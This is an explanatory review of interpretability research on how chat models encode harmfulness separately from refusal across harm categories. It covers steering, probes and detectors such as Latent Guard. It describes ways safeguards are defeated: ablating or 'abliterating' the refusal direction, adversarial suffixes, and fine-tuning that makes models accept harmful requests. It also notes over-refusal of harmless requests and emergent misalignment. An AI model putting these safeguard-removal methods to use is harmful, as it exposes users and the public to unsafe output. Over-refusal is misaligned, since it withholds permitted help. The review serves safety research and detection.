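# How language models represent harmfulness across harm categories, and how jailbreaks affect it

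## How harmfulness and refusal are read from a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. To turn one into a chat assistant, companies train it further to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt, or an alteration of the model itself, that gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In models with public weights, researchers have found internal signals that track whether a request is harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that these differ from the signals that produce a refusal. It is less clear whether harmfulness is one signal or several. A model might represent a request about malware and a request about self-harm in the same way or quite differently, and a jailbreak might affect only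 one of them.

### Tokens, layers and the chat template

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of usually a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from the same token and earlier ones, and a feed-forward step (MLP), which transforms what is already there. Both steps add their result to the vector and do not replace it. For token i:

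x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ at the next layer = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

A chat model does not receive the user's words bare. Software wraps them in a chat template, a fixed frame of markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. Here is a harmless request from the slides of Zhao and colleagues, in a simple template like that of Meta's Llama 2:

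| Part of the prompt | Name of the position |
|---|---|
| marker that opens the user's turn | |
| How to make a cake | |
| ? | last request token (t_inst in the papers) |
| marker that closes the user's turn | last prompt token (t_post-inst) |

Some templates add another marker to open the assistant's turn, in which case the last prompt token is the end of that marker. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the question mark is the first position where the model has access to the whole request. The template tokens after it add no information about cakes, but the model still processes each of them before producing the first word of its answer. Researchers usually read harmfulness at the last request token and refusal at the last prompt token.

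### Directions, and how to read and change them

Most of this research looks for a property along a direction in the space of activations, since single numbers in a vector seldom have a clear meaning. The standard way to find one is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations of each set at a chosen token and layer, and subtracts:

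v = m₁ − m₀

where m₁ is the harmful average and m₀ the harmless one. If the harmful set comes from one category only, v is a category direction. If it pools all categories, v is a general harm direction. The subtraction picks up everything in which the two sets differ on average, wanted or not. When the harmful prompts are mostly about crime and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, v will contain topic as well as harm. Some studies therefore use matched pairs, which share topic and sentence form and differ in intent: a request to claim someone else's tax refund with a stolen ID, say, against a request to file one's own.

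Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. Whether that counts as close depends on the comparison. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so 0.5 is far more overlap than chance would give. But at 0.5, only a quarter of the squared length of either vector lies along the other.

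Two interventions test what a direction does. Steering adds it to the activations while the model runs, with a strength α:

x′ = x + αv

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it, where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

For example, if an activation is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), steering at strength 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). Steering moves every activation by the same amount, while ablation sets each activation's component along the direction to zero and leaves its other components unchanged.

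A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property. It is often just a weighted sum of the activation values, compared with a threshold. Researchers commonly score a probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it, which is why the interventions matter. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can interpret many of these features by looking at the texts that activate them. Unlike a difference in means, this method doesn't need harm labels in advance.

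### The single refusal direction of 2024

Much of the later work starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took 128 harmful instructions from existing test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They computed a difference in means between the two sets at every layer and at every template token after the request. From these candidate directions, they kept the one that worked best on a separate validation set, where ablating it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and the model's behaviour had to change little otherwise. They therefore chose the direction by its effect on refusal, although the prompts used to compute it differed in harmfulness.

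Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. In all 13 models, ablating the direction reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B declined, saying yoga could be dangerous. The added direction may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it may have forced a refusal for which the model then produced a plausible reason. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

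Arditi and colleagues also built the ablation permanently into the weights. Llama 2 7B, altered in this way, gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but to 22.6% with its default system prompt, which explicitly tells it to avoid harmful content. They guessed that the edit disables the built-in refusal and leaves the ability to follow instructions intact. This suggests that the altered model still distinguishes harmful from harmless content, since it could hardly follow an instruction to avoid harmful content otherwise.

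Adversarial suffixes are machine-optimised strings that jailbreak a model when an attacker appends them to a request. Arditi and colleagues found that one such suffix in Qwen 1.8B lowered activation along the refusal direction at the last token to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. They noted the contrast with earlier work by Andy Zou and colleagues, who had found a representation of harmfulness that suffixes barely altered. The evidence from one model and one suffix is thin, and the two teams may well have measured different things.

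According to Zhao and colleagues, later researchers often assumed that the refusal direction also represented harmfulness, and used it to predict whether a request was harmful. For example, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) calls the direction found by the standard extraction method a "harmfulness direction", though the paper is about refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues also challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. They trained directions with gradient descent, whereas Arditi's team had averaged activations, and found whole cones in activation space within which every direction controls refusal. Arditi's team had presented their result only as an existence proof, which offered little evidence about how best to extract such a direction.

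### Where the harm categories come from

Researchers need prompts sorted by category to test whether weapons or hate has its own direction in a model's activations, and the categories nearly always come from a policy document. One widely used set is CatQA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) built in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* to check whether a repair method restores a model's safety after further training. Its 550 harmful questions cover 11 categories taken from a combined list of uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. Each category has five subcategories of ten questions.

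| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Illegal activity | weapons; drugs; cybercrime; human trafficking; robbery and theft |
| Child abuse | physical abuse; emotional abuse; sexual exploitation; online predation; neglect |
| Hate, harassment and violence | hatred of racial or ethnic groups; intolerance of religions; violence based on gender; online bullying; extremism and terrorism |
| Malware and viruses | ransomware; spyware; adware; trojans; malicious software in general |
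| Physical harm | self-harm; weapon making; assault; handling of dangerous materials; unsafe practices |
| Economic harm | manipulation of markets; financial fraud; theft of intellectual property; investment scams; job scams |
| Fraud and deception | phishing; scams; counterfeiting; identity theft; false advertising |
| Adult content | erotic text; pornography; nude images; explicit sexual dialogue; adult humour |
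| Political campaigning | lobbying; activism; election adverts; misinformation about politics; partisan comment |
| Privacy violation | doxxing; surveillance; data theft; tracking of someone's location; making deepfakes |
| Tailored financial advice | retirement planning; tax; debt; property investment; other personal investment |

The list makes sense as a record of what two companies did not want their products used for, but it is an odd way to divide up kinds of harm. Weapons appear under both illegal activity and physical harm. Self-harm is grouped with assault and weapon making instead of having its own category. Cyber offences are split among malware, illegal activity (cybercrime), fraud (phishing) and privacy (data theft). Retirement planning is included because a company restricted it, though few people would call it harmful in the way that ransomware is.

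A category direction is an average over all the questions with that label, so a "physical harm" direction from CatQA blends self-harm with weapon making, and there is no separate weapons direction at the category level. The directions for illegal activity and physical harm will also tend to be more similar than they otherwise would, because both categories contain weapons questions. Agreement between datasets doesn't help much when they share a list of categories. *Safety Arithmetic* (2024) lists the same 11 categories for HEx-PHI, a test set of 330 harmful instructions. BeaverTails, a much larger collection that appears alongside CatQA in *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024), has 14.

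### When two representations count as separate

A researcher may extract two directions from a model's activations, such as one from malware requests and one from self-harm requests, or one for harmfulness and one for refusal. To help judge whether they are separate representations, the researcher can measure the angle between them, compare their causal effects, and test whether each can change without the other.

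The simplest way to compare two directions is to measure the angle between them. If they are at right angles, adding one to the activation doesn't change the reading along the other at that layer. Later layers transform the activation non-linearly, so they can turn a push along one direction into a change along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that orthogonality does not guarantee independence under intervention. They proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the other unaffected across the layers, and they still found several refusal directions that met it. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where independence fails. Category-specific vectors at right angles to the general harm direction at one layer usually strengthened it in later layers.

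Comparing the causal effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions requires an outcome that the two should affect differently. The refusal rate is a poor choice because steering along either direction makes a model refuse. The reply-inversion task avoids this problem. The model must say whether a request could cause harm, so judging the request harmful should lead it to answer yes, while steering towards refusal favours a no. The strength of steering still matters, because two vectors can seem to have different effects when one is merely longer, and steering too strongly produces activations that no real prompt would.

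Independent change is the most demanding test because it needs cases in both directions. In one case, a jailbreak lowers the refusal signal but leaves the harmfulness signal high. In the other, the model refuses a harmless request although its harmfulness signal stays low. For two harm categories, the test would need one change to the model that weakens only the malware signal and another that weakens only the self-harm signal. Neuroscientists use this reasoning to divide memory into declarative memory, for facts and events, and procedural memory, for skills. But the philosopher Carl Craver (2004), in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting*, argued that the inference has limits. He accepted it for memory but rejected a very similar argument that would split the self into as many selves as there are mechanisms behind it.

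Passing all three tests would still leave open how many harm categories a model has. On a popular view in the philosophy of science, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* describes how scientists have used this view to revise their categories, splitting a supposed kind when they find two mechanisms behind it. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, objected that mechanisms alone cannot settle how to divide kinds, because it is partly a matter of convention which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and the next begins. Two harm mechanisms may be the same in outline and different in detail, and no level of detail is uniquely correct. A researcher could therefore find one kind of harm in CatQA, or 11,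 or 55, depending on how much difference they decide to count. Any division has to fit the causes at work in the model, but in practice the choice also depends on its purpose. For example, someone building a filter for all harmful requests can ignore differences that matter for monitoring weapons requests.

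## Harmfulness at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the prompt

Zhao and colleagues first found that chat models refused harmful requests significantly less often when the template tokens after the user's request were deleted. The model may compute whether to refuse while it processes these tokens. Or a model that learned to refuse inside a complete template may stop behaving like an assistant without part of it. Deleting the tokens cannot distinguish these explanations, but it gave the team a reason to compare the last request token with the last prompt token. The model has access to the whole request at both, so a difference between them would reflect what it computes in between.

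### Four groups of requests

A chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart in ordinary data. If the activations form two clusters, the clusters could reflect either property. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected requests without jailbreaks and sorted them into four groups, by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. They used chat versions of Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3.

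The refused harmful and accepted harmless requests, on which the model behaved as intended, served as reference clusters. The team then measured which cluster the model's mistakes lay closer to. One version of the score for an activation h is:

s(h) = cos(h, refused harmful cluster) − cos(h, accepted harmless cluster)

A positive score means that the activation lies closer to the refused harmful requests. If a token position encodes harmfulness, harmful requests that the model accepted should score high and harmless requests that it refused should score low. If the position encodes refusal, the scores should be the other way round. Zhao and colleagues found one pattern at each token:

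| Requests on which the model erred | Closer cluster at the last request token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

The activations thus tended to cluster by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the prompt. When models refuse harmless requests, it is often because of an alarming word with an innocent meaning, as in a question about how to kill a process on a computer. At the last request token, these refused requests tended to cluster with other harmless requests, whereas they should cluster with harmful ones if the activations there reflected only vocabulary. This suggests that the model had already encoded the innocent meaning and refused anyway.

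The team also checked neighbouring positions. In Llama 2, for example, they scored the last three tokens of the request and every template token after it. The last request token was the only position where, averaged over the middle layers, accepted harmful requests scored high and refused harmless requests scored low in all the models. The harmfulness pattern is therefore quite local, and reading even a token or two away may give a mixture of harmfulness and refusal.

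Zhao and colleagues call the score at the last request token the model's "belief" about harmfulness and the score at the last prompt token its "belief" about refusal. Each score only measures which cluster the activation is closer to. With some jailbreaks, the refusal score fell while the harmfulness score stayed high.

The clustering alone is also consistent with a simpler explanation, which the team raised themselves. The activations at the last prompt token might still cluster by harmfulness, but with some requests misclassified. If the model represented a harmful request as harmless at that token, it would accept the request, and the activation would lie with those of harmless requests. There would then be a single harmfulness signal that is right at the end of the request and sometimes wrong by the end of the prompt. The team had to intervene on the activations to rule this out.

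### Two directions nearly at right angles

Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request by taking the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters. They also extracted a refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1, so they are nearly perpendicular.

The low cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two directions come from different tokens. A model could represent one property along different directions at different positions, which would also give a low cosine. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) makes a related point in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. The model represents moral content at the tokens of the request and the decision to refuse at a template token. He argues that the architecture itself favours near-right angles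 between them, so finding one is unsurprising.

His measurements also show that what counts as a "low" cosine depends on the token position. Activations do not spread evenly over all the available dimensions, and the participation ratio estimates how many they effectively use. At the template token where the model commits to an answer, the ratio was 14.7 in Olmo 3 7B, 8.6 in Qwen2.5 7B, 10.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and 12.8 in the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. At the tokens of the text itself, it was above 33 in the three models for which he gives a figure. Unrelated directions overlap much more when the activations use fewer dimensions. For random directions that follow the spread of the activations at this template token in Olmo 3, the 95th percentile of the cosine is 0.41, so the figure of 0.03 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions would be a misleading baseline there.

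Taking both directions from the same token avoids the problem of comparing positions. Reblitz-Richardson did this for the decision to refuse and the decision to approve or disapprove of something morally. The cosines between the two directions were 0.10 in Olmo 3, 0.08 in Llama 3.1 and 0.32 in Qwen2.5, against 95th percentiles of 0.41, 0.51 and 0.42. He considers the separation clear in Olmo and Llama but marginal in Qwen, where it depends on how he standardised the activations. Moral judgement is broader than harmfulness, so this result supports Zhao and colleagues' conclusion but does not replicate their measurement.

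### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues steered the models with each direction. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates did not show how the directions differed. So they used the reply-inversion task, in which judging a request harmful and refusing it require opposite answers.

In each prompt, they described what a user wants to do, asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a user who wants to make a cake, the unsteered model answers "No". If the harmfulness direction makes the model treat the cake as harmful, steering with it should change the answer to "Certainly". If the refusal direction only promotes refusal, the answer should remain "No", since that is the closest thing to a refusal that the task allows. The team's slides also describe the reverse case, in which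 they subtracted the harmfulness direction for a user who wants to make a bomb.

| What the user wants | No steering | Steering along harmfulness | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

For the harmless requests tested, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The unchanged "No" is weak evidence on its own, because a direction with no effect would give the same result. The bomb request provides stronger evidence about the refusal direction. Adding that direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a stronger harmfulness signal should have made the model more certain that a bomb could cause harm. This counts against the account in which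 the last prompt token holds a second, sometimes mistaken, judgement of harm.

The outcome of steering depends on which tokens the vector is added to. Adding it to the whole prompt also changes how the model processes the question and the instruction about answering. Park and colleagues, who later adapted the task, added their vectors at every layer, but only at the tokens of the embedded request. They counted an answer as "Certainly" if the word appeared in the first 40 characters.

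When Zhao and colleagues presented the work on the forum LessWrong, a commenter questioned what "refusal" meant in the reply-inversion task. In the ordinary steering experiment, the refusal rate is the share of replies that contain stock phrases such as "Sorry". In the reply-inversion task, it is the share of "No" answers. But a model that answers "No" has answered the question rather than refused to answer it. The commenter suggested that the refusal direction had therefore failed to produce a refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal, but accepted that the contrast between the two directions still held.

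The team confirmed that the refusal rate in this task was the rate of "No" answers. They replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name. They hypothesize that a model learns during fine-tuning to use certain tokens to refuse, and that the direction promotes these tokens or others with a similar meaning, depending on the context. The direction may therefore be shallower than a decision to decline. They left open whether models represent declining to answer as a separate concept. The commenter also asked what would happen if the prompt did not ask for "No" or "Certainly". The team expected that the steered model would sometimes ignore the question and decline to answer, and sometimes still give something like "No".

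This exchange limits the experiment's conclusions about refusal more than those about harmfulness. A change from "No" to "Certainly" is hard to explain as a refusal. The effect of the refusal direction is less certain, because "No" is both a typical refusal word and the correct answer for a harmless request. Neutral labels, such as A for harmful and B for harmless, would help. With these labels, steering along harmfulness should still change the answer, while steering along refusal should leave it unchanged or make the model decline to choose.

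An experiment on Olmo 3 provides evidence that doesn't depend on the word "No". When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction, the refusal rate in his test fell from 25% to zero. The model's score for moral judgement, which is related to judging harmfulness, stayed almost the same, at 0.73 compared with 0.75.

### How the two signals are connected

Adding the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse, so the two signals are not independent, even though their directions are distinct. The simplest explanation is that the model first represents harmfulness at the end of the request, then uses this information at the template tokens to determine whether to refuse. If so, refusing a harmless request or accepting a harmful one involves a failure in the second step.

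Reblitz-Richardson tested what the second step uses with an interchange experiment in Olmo 3. He took 42 pairs of matched requests, copied part of the activation from one request into the model's run on the other, and measured how far the model's response shifted. The copied part came from a "moral subspace", three dimensions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text. As he copied more of this subspace, the model's moral judgements kept shifting, but its refusals shifted no further once he had copied a single harm direction. This supports the view that refusal in Olmo 3 depends on harmfulness and makes little use of the model's wider moral knowledge. However, about three-quarters of what drives refusal lay outside the moral subspace, so harmfulness as he measured it is only part of the explanation. By contrast, refusals in Llama 3.1 drew on broader moral content.

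A multilingual model gives a more natural example of the gap between detecting harm and refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that the model detected harm fairly uniformly in English and several Indian languages but refused unevenly across them. The harm signal peaked at layer 9 and was weak even there, with harmful and harmless requests a little less than one standard deviation apart. The change in the residual stream that accompanied refusal grew steadily, from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Its cosine with the harm direction did not exceed 0.10 at any layer. This comparison has the advantage of measuring the refusal change and the harm direction within the same layer.

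One result in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* fits less well with the steering experiments of Zhao and colleagues. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass affected refusal words, but the effect faded before the model's output. The harmfulness direction may be too weak in this model to cause refusal, or the steering may have needed more layers or more strength. The connection from harmfulness to refusal in Qwen2 and Llama may not be equally strong in other models.

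Conversations in which an attacker works towards a harmful request over several turns also provide some evidence. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that directions from the request tokens usually separated the classes better than directions from the template tokens, and that the cosine similarity between the two kinds was small. But the paper's template-token directions separate successful attacks from failed ones. An attack can fail without a refusal, so these directions are only a rough stand-in for the refusal direction.

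### Harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories

Zhao and colleagues also extracted the directions separately for each risk category and found that the harmfulness direction may vary between categories, while the refusal direction is more consistent. This is the first sign in their work that harmfulness might be several signals. The difference may arise because requests about malware and self-harm have little in common at the end of the user's text, but the model can refuse both with the same few words.

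The difference could also come partly from the method, since a difference in means picks up topic as well as harm. A direction from malware requests may also contain computing, and one from self-harm requests may also contain health and emotion. The two would then differ even if the model represented harm the same way in both. Topic should matter less at the last prompt token, where the model is about to start its answer, because many answers to harmful requests begin alike. Park and colleagues started from the variation between categories and used matched pairs, which keep much of the topic out of the direction.

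The low dimensionality of activations at the template tokens could have a similar effect. If they use only about 8 to 15 dimensions, as Reblitz-Richardson measured, refusal directions from different categories have less room to differ there than harmfulness directions do at the end of the request. Some of the consistency that Zhao and colleagues found might therefore come from the token position rather than from refusal. A fair comparison would measure how similar unrelated directions are at each token, and how much more similar the category directions are.

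Refusal directions are more consistent across categories but not identical, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports differences between them. Harmfulness directions for two categories could also differ somewhat and still affect the model mainly through a component they share. Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion result concerns harmfulness in general, so it does not establish whether the part of a direction specific to malware or hate would also turn "No" into "Certainly".

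### Fine-tuning changes the answers more than the harmfulness signal

An attacker with access to a model's weights can fine-tune it, that is, train it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it accepts harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that this training had minimal effect on the harmfulness signal, and the model's activations at the last request token still marked the requests it accepted as harmful. Because the signal survives fine-tuning, it is useful for detecting harmful requests, and Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard on it.

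The effect of adversarial fine-tuning on the refusal signal is less clear. On their project page, Zhao and colleagues write that the fine-tuning has minimal impact on the model's beliefs about both harmfulness and refusal, but in the abstract of their conference paper they make this claim only for harmfulness. If the refusal signal also survived, the fine-tuning must have changed how later computation turns that signal into words. If the fine-tuning weakened the signal, that could be how the attack worked.

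Refusal may be easier to remove than harmfulness partly because it forms later in training. Reblitz-Richardson found that the moral subspace in Olmo 3 formed during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Later training rotated it by about 40 degrees and then left it nearly unchanged. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the pretrained model, so later training must have built most of it. A short round of fine-tuning may more easily undo what another short round created. This explanation is tentative because the moral subspace is not the same as the harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues.

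In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model to produce unsafe content in one area leads to unsafe behaviour in many others. Zhao and colleagues also conjecture that this happens because fine-tuning often acts on shallow refusal representations, which the model shares across domains. Weakening refusal of one kind of request would then weaken it for others. Harmfulness representations are more specific to a category, so training that acted on them directly might affect other categories less. The team left testing this to future work.

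The conjecture would explain why a model trained to accept one kind of harmful request begins to accept others. It explains less well why a model would give harmful answers to harmless questions, where there was nothing to refuse. It also assumes that fine-tuning changed the refusal signal, which is hard to reconcile with the project page's statement that this signal barely changed. One could test the conjecture by fine-tuning a model on a single category, measuring the harmfulness and refusal signals for all the others, and checking whether unsafe behaviour spreads most to the categories where the refusal signal drops most.

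## How far the harmfulness direction depends on the method of reading it

Developers can stop a model from refusing by fine-tuning it or by removing Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction from its weights, which is called abliteration. If an abliterated model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, its recognition of harm does not depend on that direction. Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested this in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* on 12 small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The study compared the base (pretrained only), instruction-tuned and abliterated versions of one model from each of four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3).

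### Harm detection without refusal

Llorente-Saguer fitted each direction on 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard test set, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. He tested it on other prompts from both and on three collections he had not used for fitting. One of these, XSTest, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Base models have no chat template, so he gave all the models the bare request and combined its tokens' activations by max pooling, which takes the highest value in each dimension across the tokens. For example, if a request has two tokens with activations (1, 5) and (4, 2), max pooling gives (4, 5). The result need not match any single token's activation.

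A plain difference in means reached an average AUROC of 0.975. Llorente-Saguer then adjusted the direction by gradient ascent to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones more often. The adjusted direction was only about 9 degrees from the original on average, and it reached an AUROC of 0.982. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it detected 79.7% of harmful ones.

Removing refusal made little difference to AUROC, with the abliterated models averaging within 0.003 of the instruction-tuned ones across the four families. Individual families varied more, and Qwen2.5 fell from 0.988 to 0.981. Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 81% to 78% on average, and from 83% to 72% in Qwen2.5, although the confidence intervals for Qwen2.5 overlap widely. The base models averaged an AUROC of 0.981, so harmful requests were already separable before any chat training.

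A direction that merely separated crime from everyday topics would also survive abliteration. The XSTest results are some evidence against this explanation, because the XSTest prompts use alarming words with innocent meanings. The average AUROC for separating harmful prompts from these was at least 0.975 for each of the three harmful test sets.

### What a high AUROC can hide

AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones that flag half of all harmless prompts. Suppose 30 of 100 harmful prompts score above every harmless prompt, while the other 70 each score above 91% of them. The AUROC is then 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.91 = 0.937, which looks excellent. But to keep false alarms at 1%, the threshold must lie above 99% of harmless prompts, so the detector misses all 70.

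ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier from Google, had almost exactly these overall figures in Llorente-Saguer's comparison:

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B classifier) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B classifier) | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Adjusted direction, average of 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference in means, average of 12 models | 0.975 | 70.6% |
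| Latent Guard (Zhao and colleagues' detector) | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9B classifier) | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The two directions differ by 0.007 in AUROC but by nine percentage points in detection rate. One remedy is to give more weight to the thresholds that matter in practice. For example, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) computes AUROC on a logarithmic scale, using only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

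A detector's stated false-alarm rate depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, calibrated a detector called MTK to give 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions. On prompts from real chatbot users, its false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. After recalibrating, they found that some detectors with a high AUROC still missed much of a particular family of jailbreaks. A detector could miss a harm category in the same way. If self-harm requests made up 5% of a test set, it could miss all of them and still have a high overall detection rate.

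### Two directions 73 degrees apart

Researchers must also decide how to turn the activations at a request's tokens into one vector. They can use only the last token's activation, or they can use max pooling, which picks up signals that are strong at only a few tokens but is sensitive to outliers. Neither is always better. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) measured environmental, social and governance content in company text and found that the last token worked best for environmental content and max pooling worked best for social and governance content.

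Llorente-Saguer compared the two methods on the four instruction-tuned models, this time with the chat template. He fitted one direction to max-pooled activations and another to activations at the last prompt token. Within the same layer, the two directions were 73 degrees apart on average (a cosine of about 0.29). Each direction had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of activations it was fitted to.

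A model with two dimensions can show how this is possible. Suppose a dangerous word raises the first dimension to 4 at its own token. Attention then carries this information to the last prompt token, where it raises the second dimension to 3. Harmless requests leave both dimensions at 0. Max pooling over the request gives (4, 0) for harmful prompts, while the last prompt token gives (0, 3). The two harm directions are at right angles even though they come from the same information.

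Each direction in this example would fail on the other kind of activation, but the real max-pooled direction scored 0.983 on last-token activations, and the real last-token direction scored 0.940 on max-pooled ones. AUROC depends on the gap between harmful and harmless scores relative to their spread, so a small but consistent difference along a direction is enough to produce a high AUROC.

Llorente-Saguer also removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted new directions to what was left. With max pooling, AUROC changed by at most 0.02, so the max-pooled signal did not depend on the last-token direction. At the last prompt token, AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40. The exact size of this fall is uncertain because the paper gives both 0.601 and 0.813 for Llama 3.2 in what appears to be the same test.

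However, the comparison changes more than the pooling. Arditi and colleagues constructed their refusal direction from a difference in means at the last prompt token, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations there cluster by refusal. The 73-degree angle might therefore reflect two ways of reading harmfulness, the difference between harmfulness and refusal, or both. Llorente-Saguer concludes that he cannot tell from his measurements whether the directions are two views of one feature or belong to separate features.

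At a 1% false-alarm rate, reading at the last prompt token detected 90.8% of ordinary harmful requests, compared with 69.3% at the final token of the bare request. This is unsurprising because models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so a refusal signal predicts harm well.

The advantage may not hold for jailbreaks. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes at the last prompt token of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes detected about 95% of plain harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. In all 279 missed prompts where token matching located the original request, the same probe detected harm at the request's tokens. But flagging a prompt whenever any token scored high also flagged every safe XSTest prompt. A probe trained at one position can give misleading scores at others, whereas Llorente-Saguer fitted a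 new direction to the pooled activations.

### A removal test that cannot count harm signals

Llorente-Saguer argues that under each method of reading, the harm signal is concentrated along a single direction. As evidence, he removed the difference in means from max-pooled activations of bare requests and fitted a new direction. The new direction had an average AUROC of only 0.598 and was close to guessing in two of the four models.

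This test provides little evidence about whether harmfulness is one signal or several. Removing the difference in means makes the harmful and harmless averages identical in the fitting data, so no remaining direction can separate the two groups by their averages. The test can therefore give a result near 0.5 even if the model has several harm signals.

For example, suppose malware requests have activation (2, 0), self-harm requests (0, 2) and harmless requests (0, 0). With equal numbers of each harmful kind, the difference in means is (1, 1). Removing the component along this direction moves malware requests to (1, −1) and self-harm requests to (−1, 1), and leaves harmless requests at (0, 0). Half of the harmful prompts then score above the harmless ones along the only remaining direction, and half score below. The AUROC is therefore 0.5, even though the model represents the two categories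 along separate dimensions.

### Why an angle alone does not show two concepts

The direction for a concept can also change from layer to layer. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) computed the difference in means between the same self-harm posts and control posts at every layer of four models. The average cosine was 0.76 to 0.92 between directions from adjacent layers, but 0.14 to 0.38 between directions from the first and last thirds of the network. A researcher who compared a self-harm direction from an early layer with a malware direction from a late one could therefore find a wide angle between them that came only from the difference in depth.

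Different extraction methods can give very different vectors for one property, even at the same layer and token. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) extracted vectors for traits such as politeness and sentiment both by difference in means and by taking the direction of greatest variance. The cosine similarity between the two vectors for a trait ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with either gave similar scores for that trait.

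Their explanation is that later layers ignore some directions. If a small push along n barely changes the output, v and v + n have nearly the same effect, even though a long n can make the angle between them wide. The experiment is weaker evidence than the argument, because two vectors that both had little effect on the model would also give similar scores. But the argument shows why a wide angle between the malware and self-harm directions would not by itself mean that the model treats the two harms differently.

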